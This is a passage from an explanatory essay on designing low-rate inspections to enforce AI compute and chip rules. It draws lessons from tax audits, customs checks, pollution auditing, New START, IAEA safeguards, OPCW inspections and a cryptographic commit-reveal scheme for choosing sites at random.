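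Listing every possible combination of visits quickly becomes impractical as the number of sites grows, and 500 data centers are far more than eight terminals. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) presents methods for much larger problems. A spreadsheet is enough when any inspector can visit any site, as in the example with 15 visits.

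### Visiting past offenders more often

Penalties have legal limits, and sometimes the largest fine is smaller than the profit from a violation. The deterrence condition then can't be met, because even an operator that is certain to be caught comes out ahead. Yet firms under weak environmental rules comply more than this would suggest. *Regulatory dealing* (1999) notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it saw and that expected penalties were small compared with the cost of compliance, but firms still complied a significant part of the time.

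In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington described how a regulator can sort firms into two groups and inspect one much more often than the other. A firm that fails an inspection moves into the closely watched group. It has a reason to comply there, because passing an inspection returns it to the group that the regulator rarely inspects.

Suppose that violating saves an operator $1 million a year, that the maximum fine is $0.8 million, and that the operator keeps the savings even if it is caught. Even inspecting all 500 sites every year would then deter nobody. The inspectorate could instead divide the sites into two groups. In the relaxed group, 10% of sites get a visit each year, and a violation brings no fine but moves the site to the strict group. In the strict group, half the sites get a visit each year, violators pay the full fine, and sites that pass return to the relaxed group.

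An operator in the strict group expects to gain $0.6 million this year by violating ($1 million minus half of $0.8 million). If it complies, it has a 50% chance of returning to the relaxed group. If the operator values next year's money at 90% of this year's, being in the relaxed group is worth about $1.56 million more than being in the strict one, so the chance of returning is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × $1.56 million, or about $0.7 million. This is more than it expects to gain by violating, so it complies. Over time, about a sixth of the sites are in the strict group, so 83 sites comply in any year, and the inspectorate makes 83 visits in total.

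In this version, the 83 sites in the strict group comply, which is much better than none, but the 417 in the relaxed group still violate the rule. That may be tolerable when the rule limits minor pollution, but not when it prohibits dangerous training runs.

The strict group has to be unpleasant even for operators who comply there if it is to deter those in the relaxed group as well. Suppose violating gains an operator $1 million, and the fine leaves it $1 million worse off than if it had complied. Deterrence then requires a 50% chance of detection, or 250 visits a year for 500 sites. If a failed inspection also means three years of frequent visits, license reviews and worried customers, at a cost of $1 million a year, the total loss is $4 million and the required chance falls to 20%, or 100 visits a year. If this worked, few sites would be in the strict group, so the extra visits there would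 add little to the total.

BIS's watch list already works somewhat like this. But smugglers can set up a new company with a clean record, so the record needs to follow the owners, managers and chips as well as the company's name.

The evidence for Harrington's scheme is mixed. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested it in a laboratory by moving participants between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. Compliance responded less sharply than the model predicts, and mistakes in working out the best choice could explain the difference. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the result need not hold if firms differ and the regulator doesn't know what compliance costs them. *Regulatory dealing* proposes another explanation for the puzzle, in which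 the agency overlooks some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. So an inspectorate has good reason to visit past offenders more often, but it shouldn't count on the exact savings the model predicts.

### Unknown payoffs and powerful states

All of these calculations depend on b and c, which the inspectorate has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it may pay for visits that don't deter violations. Suppose it believes that c is 9b and sets the detection probability at 11%. If c is really only 5b, deterrence requires a probability of about 17%, and at 11% the operator can expect to gain 0.34b by violating.

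The inspectorate can partly protect itself by planning for a range. If c could be anywhere from 4b to 9b, a detection probability of 20% covers every case, at twice the cost of planning only for 9b. Too many visits waste some money, but slightly too few can lose the whole benefit, so it makes sense to err on the high side. The airport police dealt with uncertainty by giving the program several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and probability. In one test with two types, changing the probability of either from 10% to 90% made no difference to the schedule. This is reassuring about errors in the mix of attackers but not about errors in the payoffs, and Pita and colleagues say their guarantee depends on modeling the rewards accurately.

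A real inspectorate also faces many operators with different payoffs. Some would comply without any visits, and a few would cheat at almost any rate. Raising the rate therefore improves compliance gradually rather than suddenly, so small errors in setting the rate are less serious. Field evidence is needed to show how taxpayers and traders respond to low inspection rates.

Avenhaus reports that arms control officials have often criticized analysts for assuming that a state might break a treaty it has ratified. The reply is that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what it would get by cheating, so studying violations doesn't imply an accusation.

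The other objection is that governments don't calculate risks the way a company would. A leader who fears losing a war, or losing office, may gamble on poor odds. The deterrence condition assumes that a violator cares only about the average result, so the rate it gives would be too low to deter that leader. Becker's result about risk-lovers suggests putting more effort into raising the chance of detection than into threatening heavier sanctions. It doesn't show how much more, and nobody has good data on how heads of government would treat a 30% chance of exposure over a secret training run.

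Weak penalties are the hardest problem. A major power caught in a violation is penalized only if other governments agree to act, and they may need its trade or fear its army. Suppose sanctions would impose a loss of 9b, but there is only a 50% chance that anyone applies them, and the violator keeps its gain of b if they don't. Deterrence then requires a 20% probability of detection, compared with 10% if sanctions were certain. If the chance of sanctions is 10%, even certain detection is only just enough, and below 10% no number of inspectors can deter the violation.

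But some losses don't depend on a vote. If a state breaks a limit on AI training and the others find out, they can resume their own training, and the violator loses the agreement and the lead it hoped to gain. Inspectors can also reduce b by finding violations sooner. Avenhaus models a facility where a thorough inspection at the end of each year always exposes a violation, and the violator's gain grows with the time until discovery. With no other visits, deterrence requires a penalty worth at least a full year's gain. Adding one visit halfway through the year halves the longest time a violation can last, so a penalty worth half a year's gain is enough, provided the visit never misses a violation and raises no false alarms. If the visit misses half of all violations, the best time for it is a third of the way through the year, and the penalty has to be worth two-thirds of a year's gain.

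This works for violations that bring gradual gains, such as renting chips to a forbidden customer. It works for a training run only if inspectors arrive before the run is finished, since the state can copy the completed model and keep it whatever the inspectors find.

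## What do tax audits and customs checks show about low inspection rates?

Tax offices have long had to keep many people honest with few inspections, and they do better than the deterrence condition suggests. In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same reasoning to tax evasion, treating it as a gamble. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2023) calls this the canonical model.

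Suppose someone hides income to save $1,000 in tax, and the fine is 75% of the unpaid tax. If the tax office finds out, the evader must pay the $1,000 plus a $750 fine. Evasion therefore saves money on average unless the chance of detection is at least 57%.

Real audit rates are far below that. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) started about 307,000 audits of individuals in fiscal year 2025, down from about 387,000 the year before, according to Treasury inspector general figures reported by Taxgirl (2026). It processed almost 162.8 million individual returns in the same year, according to WICPA's *IRS highlights achievements in 2025 Data Book report* (2026). That is roughly one audit for every 530 returns, or 0.19%. If an audit were the only way to get caught, the fine would have to be more than 500 times the unpaid tax to make evasion unprofitable on average.

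The IRS audits rich people at higher rates. Its *Compliance presence* gives the rates for tax year 2021, the latest year closed to new audits. The IRS examined 6.6% of people with incomes of $10 million or more, 3.9% of those between $5 million and $10 million, and 0.9% of those between $1 million and $5 million. Even at 6.6%, the fine would have to be about 14 times the unpaid tax to cancel the expected gain from evasion.

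Yet most people pay most of what they owe. In 1995 the Minnesota Department of Revenue sent about 20,000 residents a letter saying that, according to IRS audits, filers voluntarily pay 93% of the income tax they owe. The letter was part of an experiment that its director describes in Coleman (1996), *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*.

### Income that someone else reports

Much of the explanation is that an audit is only one way of getting caught. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. Tax officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and deliberately left the rest unaudited. The auditors found substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported, but almost none on income that employers, banks and other third parties had already reported to the tax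 office. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most income in Denmark.

Someone who leaves out wages that an employer has reported is almost certain to be caught, however few audits there are. The audit rate therefore looks too low to explain compliance only if it is mistaken for the probability of detection. Kleven and colleagues conclude that the gambling model fits their results well once it separates income reported by third parties from income reported only by the taxpayer.

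The IRS also relies heavily on computers that compare tax returns with reports from employers and other third parties. In fiscal year 2025 it closed 987,460 cases based on these comparisons, about twice its 497,621 audits. It closed another 592,773 cases under a program that uses such reports to find people who filed no return and prepare returns for them.

A compute regulator could check chip ownership the same way. Nvidia and the server makers know what they sold, and landlords and power companies know roughly what they supply. If a company declared 9,000 chips but the manufacturer's records showed that it bought 10,000, a clerk could find the gap in an afternoon. An inspectorate that visited a random tenth of all sites each year would take ten years on average just to reach that company's site.

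Matching can't replace visits, though. If the company declares all 10,000 chips and later sells 1,000 of them secretly, its declaration still agrees with the manufacturer's records, so someone has to look in the racks to find that chips are missing. Matching also works best when the third party has nothing to gain from lying. A large employer has little reason to hide one worker's wages, but a reseller that supplies a smuggler shares the profit.

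A chip's use is much harder to confirm through a third party than its sale, just as a plumber's cash income is harder to confirm than a salary. The operator and its customer know who rented the machines and for what, but both may want to keep this secret. Inspectors should therefore spend relatively few of their visits on facts they can check against records, and more on how the chips are used.

### Threatening people with an audit

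The Minnesota experiment tested what happens when a tax office raises the chance of a check from very low to almost certain. In January 1995 the state's revenue commissioner wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers. The letter said that the department would closely examine the state and federal returns they were about to file, and might also examine earlier years if it found irregularities. A control group twice as large received no letter.

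Coleman compared how much each group's reported income and state tax had changed since the previous year. The table shows how much larger the average change was in the group that received the letter, for people with incomes below $100,000. "High risk" means people who had business or farm income and paid estimated tax during the year, so they had more opportunity to evade.

| Group | Extra income reported | Extra state tax |
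|---|---|---|
| All low and middle incomes | $1,131 | $87 |
| High risk | $2,004 | $186 |
| Low risk | $670 | $36 |

The $87 was about 6% of the tax these people paid, and the $186 was almost 10%. Because the sample had a larger share of risky taxpayers than the state, Coleman weighted the results to match the population. The gain in tax then fell to $41, which could have been chance. A more precise measure, the amount still owed or refunded at the end of the year, showed a gain of $51 that was very unlikely to be chance.

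*Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Christian, Slemrod and Blumenthal, 2001), a later analysis of the same experiment, found no statistically significant effect on people who had no self-employment or farm income and paid no estimated tax. This fits the Danish results, since people whose income the tax office can already see have little more to report when threatened with an audit.

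A gain of 6% is small, given that an examination was nearly certain. Many of these people were presumably honest already, and others may have doubted that an examiner would find anything. An inspectorate that raised its inspection rate from 2% to 10% should expect a smaller response from similar people.

The most responsive group Coleman identified was the 1% or so of taxpayers with middling incomes, business or farm income, and large deductions. They paid $736 more tax than similar people in the control group, though Coleman warns that searching for the most responsive groups tends to exaggerate the effect. Some seem to have sent in extra money before they filed, to reduce the risk of a penalty. A letter from a chip regulator shortly before a reporting deadline could have the same effect on companies tempted to leave something out.

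The results for people with incomes over $100,000 were stranger. Christian and colleagues report that their tax fell sharply compared with the control group. Coleman is less definite. The average fall was $288, with a standard error of $2,482, because incomes varied widely and the group had only 582 people, including controls. A statistical test less sensitive to extreme incomes did detect a fall. However, 21% of those who received the letter declared additions to their income, compared with 13% of the controls.

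Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, suggest that rich taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation, which gives them a reason to report a low tax liability at first. The evidence for this is thin, but these taxpayers are the closest match in the experiment to an AI company with a legal department, because they had more money and probably better advice than the others.

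### Does the stated probability matter?

Letters can also increase tax compliance for reasons that have little to do with the odds of an audit. Bergolo and colleagues worked with Uruguay's tax authority to send letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms, which together paid more than $200 million a year in taxes. Some letters gave information about audits, including their likelihood and the possible size of penalties, and the researchers varied these figures at random.

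Firms that received letters about audits paid more tax, but the audit probability stated in the letters made little difference. If firms had been weighing costs and benefits, those told of a higher probability should have increased their payments more. Bergolo and colleagues think the letters frightened people, who then paid little attention to the numbers.

A small inspectorate could write to every exporter and small cloud company on its list for the price of postage, and many would probably take more care. However, it can't assume that announcing an inspection rate of 11% instead of 9% will deter more companies. It would also be unwise to send letters year after year without making any visits, because the fear of inspection can wear off.

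A company with billions of dollars' worth of chips would probably study its odds of being inspected more carefully than a shopkeeper in Montevideo studies the odds of a tax audit. If so, the stated inspection rate would matter more to the company, as would any evidence that the inspectorate was not keeping to that rate.

### What people do after a check

In the Danish study, people who had been audited declared more self-reported income the following year than those who had not. Threatening letters, which the researchers sent at random to people in both halves of the sample, had a similar effect. Neither the audits nor the letters changed the income that third parties reported, which was already almost entirely correct.

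In Minnesota, people whose previous return the state tax department had corrected during processing also reported more income and paid more tax after receiving later letters. They did so even when the letter made no threat and said only that most people pay honestly. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) found a lasting fall in injuries at Californian workplaces chosen at random for safety inspections.

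These averages don't show how people behave after an audit misses their evasion. Those people have seen the auditor's methods fail, and may evade more confidently the next year. Data center inspectors should worry about this more than tax offices do, because an operator that disguises a forbidden training run during one visit has good reason to think it can do so again. Inspectors could reduce that confidence by varying what they check and by not telling operators exactly what they looked at.

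### Random checks as a measuring tool

Inspectors can find fewer violations because they inspect less or because compliance has improved. Revenue from IRS audits fell from $10.0 billion to $6.5 billion between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, largely because of staff cuts, according to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025*. Fewer auditors would collect less even if evasion had stayed the same or grown, so the drop in revenue can't be used to tell whether evasion rose or fell.

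Customs officers, too, can open only a small share of the shipments that reach a port, so they score each one for risk, using information such as the importer's record, the route and the declared goods. They mostly open shipments with high scores, so they need to open a few others at random to learn what is in the rest. The IRS also uses both computerized screening and random sampling to pick returns for audit.

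Suppose a customs service receives 100,000 shipments a year and can open 1,000. It opens the 900 with the highest risk scores and 100 chosen at random from the rest. It finds violations in 180 of the first group (20%) and two of the second (2%). The scoring is useful, since inspectors find violations ten times as often in the high-scoring shipments as in the random sample. But if 2% of the 99,100 lower-scoring shipments have violations, that is almost 2,000 violations, about 11 times as many as inspectors found in the high-scoring group.

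Suppose the high-scoring shipments yield only 90 violations the following year. Smuggling may have halved, or smugglers may have learned how to get a low score. Random checks can distinguish the two, because the violation rate in the rest of the shipments should rise in the second case. An inspectorate that drops its random checks to save money will therefore find it hard to tell whether smuggling has fallen or smugglers are evading the scoring.

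A hundred random checks are too few to reliably estimate how many violations are among the unopened shipments. If inspectors find two violations in 100 checks, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 240 to 7,000. The service would need about 1,100 random checks each year to have a good chance of noticing a rise from 2% to 4%. BIS, which does 1,840 checks a year, would have to combine several years of results to track violations this rare.

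Inspection data can also improve the scoring. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* used machine learning to estimate which US workplaces would benefit most from a safety inspection. By sending inspectors to those workplaces, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration could prevent 66% more injuries at the sites it inspected, without spending more or weakening the deterrent effect on other employers. This figure is a projection, not a trial result. The method also needs a large record of earlier inspections and injuries, which an inspectorate for AI chips would not have in its first years.

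### Random visits against inspectors' judgment

Random checks have a drawback, because inspectors often know where the trouble is. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) measured this drawback in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to receive extra inspections and left the other 479 under the usual system.

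According to J-PAL's summary of the project, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, every plant in the first group was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, or about three visits a year on average. The regulator could not choose which plants received the added visits. Plants in this group were inspected more than twice as often as the others.

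Plants only slightly increased their compliance despite the extra random visits. These visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves. Under the usual system, half of the plants had less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest could have ten. Duflo and colleagues used the results to model how the regulator chose its targets, and estimated that the visits it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have.

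The result is a strong reason not to make every inspection random, but an inspectorate can still justify making some random visits. If a chosen visit does three times as much good as a random one, an inspectorate that makes a tenth of its visits at random loses about 7% of the total benefit. In return for this small loss, it gets an unbiased estimate of how common violations are. The loss may be even smaller, because the random visits would replace the least promising of the chosen ones.

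The advantage of letting inspectors choose which sites to visit also depends on what they can know in advance. A plant that polluted heavily last year will often do so again, because cleaning up requires new equipment. Even so, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor. Someone who wants to hide a training run can choose a site with a clean record, so judgment may help a chip inspectorate less than it helped the Gujarat regulator. Random visits would then compare better with visits chosen by judgment, though nobody has tested this.

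The effect of inspections also depends on punishment. The regulator in Gujarat could close a plant or cut off its power, but it used its discretion over when to impose these costly penalties. If a plant's managers expect to get away with a warning, even three visits a year may do little to change their behavior.

### Who pays the auditor

A government with few inspectors can require companies to hire private auditors. Gujarat did this for pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that the system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the true figure was 59%. They typically reported emissions just below the limit.

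The researchers tested a different arrangement over two years, described by 3ie, an organization that funds studies of development programs. Of 473 plants in two cities, 233 had a randomly assigned auditor who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies re-checked a random sample of the audits. In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Auditors under the new rules were far less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The trial introduced random assignment, a new source for the fee, re-checks and a bonus all at once, so it can't show which had the largest effect. A regulator that copied only one of them might not get the same results.

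Nvidia audited its own customer, Megaspeed, and a law firm hired by Megaspeed conducted the census. Both checks resemble the old system in Gujarat. A chip regulator could instead pay auditors from a levy on every large data center and assign them at random. Its own small staff would mainly check the auditors.

Suppose 50 auditors each inspect ten of 500 data centers a year, and the regulator re-checks 50 of the audits at random. If re-checks always reveal the truth, an auditor who files one false report has a 10% chance of exposure, and one who files ten has a chance of about 65%. An auditor may also have more to lose than a front company does. If a false report earns a bribe of $50,000, and exposure would cost the auditor a license worth $1 million, the expected loss exceeds the bribe when the chance of a re-check is above 5%.

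However, an operator with tens of millions of dollars at stake could offer a much larger bribe. Auditors also need technical skills that few people have, and many who have them may have worked, or hope to work, for Nvidia or a large AI company. Assigning auditors at random prevents lasting ties to a particular client, but auditors may still have ties to the industry.

### A few dozen companies and states

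The tax experiments involved thousands of people, most of them with little money at stake. Exporters, resellers and small cloud companies are fairly similar to these taxpayers, and letters, third-party reports and a low rate of random visits should probably work on many of them. A regulator could test this by sending a warning to half of the companies on its list and comparing what the two halves declare. The list would have to be long, since Minnesota needed about 1,600 letters to have a good chance of detecting a 5% increase in tax.

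But an average improvement may not be enough. A 6% increase in tax payments is equally useful to a tax office whoever pays it. With a limit on training runs, though, one large violation could defeat the purpose even if every other company became more honest. Evidence that low inspection rates reduce violations on average is therefore much more relevant to chip exports than to a ban on dangerous training.

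Tax offices don't rely on low audit rates for their largest taxpayers either. In fiscal year 2025, a relatively small number of corporate audits again produced an outsized share of the IRS's recommended adjustments, according to Morgan Lewis' *Corporate Audits Remain High-Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts and Smaller Year-End Workforce* (2026). Through its Compliance Assurance Process, the IRS also works with large businesses to settle questions before they file their returns. Since five companies own most AI compute, a regulator could keep staff in regular contact with each of them and use random selection only to choose which of their sites and chips to inspect.

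Blumenthal and colleagues suggest that rich taxpayers treat audits as negotiations. If large companies treat inspections the same way, the regulator should leave little to negotiate. Inspectors can clearly establish whether a particular serial number is in a particular rack, but it may be unclear whether a job counts as training or as research on an existing model, and a company with good lawyers could argue about that for months. Agreeing on the definitions before the first visit would help.

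States differ even more from the people in these studies. A tax office can demand bank records, impose fines and take people to court, and the taxpayers who receive its letters know this. An international inspectorate could do none of these things to a major power. Third-party reporting would also be weaker. Foreign manufacturers could report the chips they had sold to a country, but if the country makes its own, its government can tell the factories what to report.

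## How do arms treaties make a few short-notice visits count?

Arms inspectors lack a tax office's powers, so they have had to get more out of each visit. The IAEA checks that countries keep their civilian nuclear material out of weapons. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia inspect each other's long-range nuclear forces. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit commercial chemical plants. The convention also lets a member state request a challenge inspection of a place it suspects.

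| Regime | Visits per year | Notice | Who chooses the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Roughly 3,000 worldwide | From a week to none | The IAEA, partly at random |
| New START (2011–2026) | Up to 18 by each side | 32 hours for the country, one hour for the site | The inspecting country |
| Chemical industry inspections | 210 in 2026 | Five days for most plants | Mostly a weighted random draw |
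| Chemical challenge inspections | None so far | 12 hours | Any member state |

In the first three, the inspected state declares in detail what it has and where. Inspectors then check a few entries against what is there.

### Eighteen visits a year

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the two governments exchanged a database of their weapons that listed the number of warheads on each missile. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory at Votkinsk, which helped American satellites track it from the start.

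Under New START, each side could make ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and eight to places such as depots and repair shops. American inspectors had 35 Russian sites to cover, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so they could reach about half in a year if every visit went to a different site. The 1991 treaty, START I, allowed 28 visits for 70 sites, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that some New START visits gathered information that had previously required two.

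The US government's legal analysis of the treaty, *New START ABA*, gives the timetable for a visit to a missile base:

1. At least 32 hours before landing, the team announces that it is coming, but not where it will go.
2. Within four hours of landing, it names the base.
3. Within an hour of that, the host stops moving missiles and anything large enough to hide one.
4. Within 24 hours, the host brings the team to the base.
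5. In a briefing of up to an hour, the host states in writing how many warheads are on each missile.
6. The team leader then chooses the missile to open.

The country gets more than a day's warning of a visit, but the base only an hour. By the time anyone there knows which missile the team wants to see, the warhead numbers are already written down. The host can't get around this by emptying the base, because if fewer than half of the base's deployed intercontinental missiles are there, the team can choose another site or go home without using up one of its visits.

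The host declares how many warheads each missile carries, so finding one extra warhead on a missile shows that the declaration is false. If the host declared only a total, it could say that other missiles carried fewer. Suppose a country with 400 missiles puts two extra warheads on each of 100 missiles, for a total of 200. If inspectors open ten missiles a year at random, they have about a 94% chance of opening at least one of the 100. If the country adds only 20 warheads, on ten missiles, the chance is about 22%. Small violations will often go undetected, but they change the military balance less.

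*New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* shows that by October 2012, in a treaty year that began in February, the United States had made 14 visits and Russia 12. Neither side had used up its visits, so both could still inspect during the last months of the year.

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus, and Russia later refused to resume them, according to AP's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* (2023). Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. The United States then withheld its own data and refused Russian inspections, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*.

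The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* (2023) predicted that satellites and other national methods would still allow a good count of missiles and bombers, but that confidence in the warhead numbers would fall. Confidence did fall, and the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) could not determine whether Russia had kept to the warhead limit throughout 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American assessment that Russia may have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of that year.

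The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. In late September the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's territory soon. That is a serious problem for any AI agreement among the three countries, because satellites can find a large data center but can't show what its chips are computing.

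### Accounts, mailboxes and seals

Much of the material the IAEA monitors is powder, liquid or gas, which can't carry a serial number. The agency therefore checks accounts. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 20,000 kg of uranium, receives 300,000 kg and ships 295,000 kg. It should have 25,000 kg left. If measurements show only 24,950 kg, 50 kg is unaccounted for. Measurement errors always produce some gap, so inspectors have to judge whether 50 kg is too large to be an error.

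The IAEA's detection goals set both an amount and a time. The amount is the significant quantity that the agency also uses to plan its samples. The time depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. It is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. An AI agreement could set its goals the same way. If a forbidden training run takes three months, a yearly check might not find it until long after the model was finished.

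Under the IAEA's standard agreement, most plants get a week's notice of a routine inspection, while those with the most sensitive material get 24 hours. The agency may also make some routine inspections without any notice, using random sampling. At some plants that make reactor fuel, it combines random visits with a "mailbox", an electronic record of what the operator has received, made and shipped. The operator updates the record regularly, can't change past entries, and keeps the items on site for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive on random days, at short notice, and compare the record with the stock. Because the operator has to file its figures before it knows whether anyone will check them, inspectors can test a whole year's accounts with a few visits.

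Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A seal can be a loop of wire or optical fiber with unique marks on its fastening. Anyone can cut it, but it is very hard to replace without leaving signs. When inspectors find a seal intact, they usually don't need to measure the contents again, so they can spend the time on something else.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the strongest version of the IAEA system. This is encouraging, but the system has been tested by at most a few known attempts to cheat. The earlier version concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system.

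### A weighted lottery for chemical plants

Most of the chemical plants on the OPCW's list make ordinary products, but some could switch to making weapons. *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015) explains how the OPCW chooses which of these plants to visit. In 2015 the list had 4,278 plants and the OPCW had money for 169 visits, so the average plant would be visited about once every 25 years. The OPCW planned another 72 visits to sites with more dangerous chemicals.

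In the early years, the OPCW first drew a country, giving each the same chance, and then drew a plant in that country. A plant in a country with only a few plants was much more likely to get a visit than one in a country with a thousand. The current method scores each plant by factors such as what it makes and how much. Plants that have never been inspected go into three pools according to their scores within their own country. In 2015, a fifth of the visits went to plants that inspectors had already inspected. Of the rest, 85% went to the highest-scoring pool, 10% to the middle one and 5% to the lowest.

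According to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), high-scoring plants made up 22% of the list and received 40% of the visits planned for 2022, so each was about 2.4 times as likely to be chosen as any other plant. But within each pool, a plant's score had little effect on its chances. Data centers vary so much in size that making each one's chance of selection proportional to its computing power would work better than using three pools.

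The convention also limits how many of these visits a country can receive in a year. The limit is three plus 5% of its declared plants, or 20 if that is lower. In the draw for 2022, some countries reached their limit and the OPCW moved their remaining visits elsewhere. A similar limit for data centers would mostly protect the United States.

Some governments complained that inspectors returned to the same plants too often, and in 2019 the OPCW made quick repeat visits less likely. A chip inspectorate should resist similar requests, because granting them would lower violators' risk of being caught in the years after a visit.

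Inspectors give five days' notice before visiting a plant chosen this way, or 48 hours if the plant handles some of the more dangerous chemicals. The OPCW (2025) approved 210 industrial inspections of all kinds for 2026 and 241 for 2027. India had pressed for 241, the usual number before the pandemic (*Agenda Item 13*, 2025).

Random inspections drawn only from declared sites can miss many others. Syria declared 26 chemical weapons sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026).

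### Why nobody has used a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with undeclared sites through challenge inspections. Any member state can request one at any place in another member state, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and must start recording the vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the landing. However, the country can wait up to 108 hours after the landing to let the team inside, so the site may have five days to prepare.

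No country has ever requested one. The usual explanation is that a request is a public accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused country used the five days to hide evidence, that country can claim that they cleared it. It can also retaliate with requests of its own. Governments therefore prefer to raise suspicions in private. A first request will also seem more hostile the longer countries go without making one.

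In 1992 the IAEA found inconsistencies in North Korea's declaration and asked to see more sites. North Korea refused, and the following year it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that 144 countries had in force at the end of 2025, the agency's inspectors can now visit suspicious places as part of their ordinary work. Baker notes that they make such visits much more often than under the older agreements, because doing so takes less political courage.

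An AI agreement could let each side make a few visits a year to places of its choice without giving a reason. If governments used these visits every year, requesting one would no longer amount to an accusation.

### Eighteen visits to data centers

A data center version of this design would start with a declaration of every AI chip, listing its serial number, site and rack. Suppose inspectors could make 18 visits a year to the 99 large sites that Epoch AI covers. If five sites were in violation and a visit always exposed a violation, random visits would have a 64% chance of catching at least one violator. With a single violator, the chance would be 18%. On a list of 500 sites, the chances would fall to 17% with five violators and just under 4% with one. The New START quota worked partly because Russia had so few bases, so an inspectorate for AI chips would need more visits or a shorter list.

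It would also have to tolerate more wrong entries. Missiles rarely move, but technicians often replace failed servers. Suppose 0.5% of the entries at an honest site are out of date. Inspectors who check 228 chips there have a 68% chance of finding at least one mismatch. If every mismatch counted as a violation, most honest operators would fail.

A mailbox could solve this if the operator had to report each replacement to it within, say, a day. Inspectors would then treat a mismatch as suspicious only if they could not explain it from the reports. An operator that had sold 2,000 chips could still report them as broken, so it would also have to keep broken chips for inspectors to count.

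Seals would be less useful on working racks than on drums of uranium, because technicians often open the racks. Cameras and a record of each opening seem more practical there. Seals would suit equipment that should stay untouched for months, such as spare chips in storage, retired servers, or the slow network links that keep small groups of chips from joining a large training run.

### A draw that neither side can rig

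Under New START, the inspecting country chose where to go. This let it use its intelligence reports, but a data center company might suspect foreign inspectors of choosing the buildings with the most interesting secrets. If the company's own government chose, nobody would trust the result. The OPCW's Director-General runs the program that randomly selects sites, so governments have to trust the organization.

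Two parties that don't trust each other or any third party can still make a fair draw. The computer scientist Manuel Blum described the basic trick in 1981 as a way to flip a coin by telephone. Suppose the inspectors and the operator want to choose one of 500 racks. Each side secretly picks a large number and gives the other its hash, which commits it to the number without revealing it. They then reveal the numbers, check them against the hashes, add them up and divide by 500. If the numbers are 731,046 and 268,415, the sum is 999,461 and the remainder is 461, so they open rack 461. (A remainder of 0 means rack 500.)

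The result is random as long as at least one side picked its number at random. In practice, the numbers would need about 80 digits, because a computer could quickly try every six-digit number and find the one that matches the hash. The side that reveals last sees the result first and may refuse to continue, so the agreement should treat an operator's refusal as a failed inspection.

To choose a site, the inspectors need to know the result before the operator does. They can get this with a small change:

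1. Both sides agree on a numbered list of sites.
2. The inspectors pick a secret number and hand over its hash.
3. The inspected country replies openly with a number of its own.
4. The inspectors work out the site and travel there without telling anyone.
5. When they name the site, they reveal their number, and the country checks the hash and repeats the sum.

Neither side can steer which site is selected, because the inspectors fix their number before they see the country's, and the country chooses its number without knowing theirs. Inspectors who dislike the selected site could still cancel the trip, so canceled visits should count against their quota. They also need a new secret number for each visit, because the country learns the old one when they reveal it. To give large sites a higher chance of selection, the two sides can list them several times, for example once for every 10,000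 chips.

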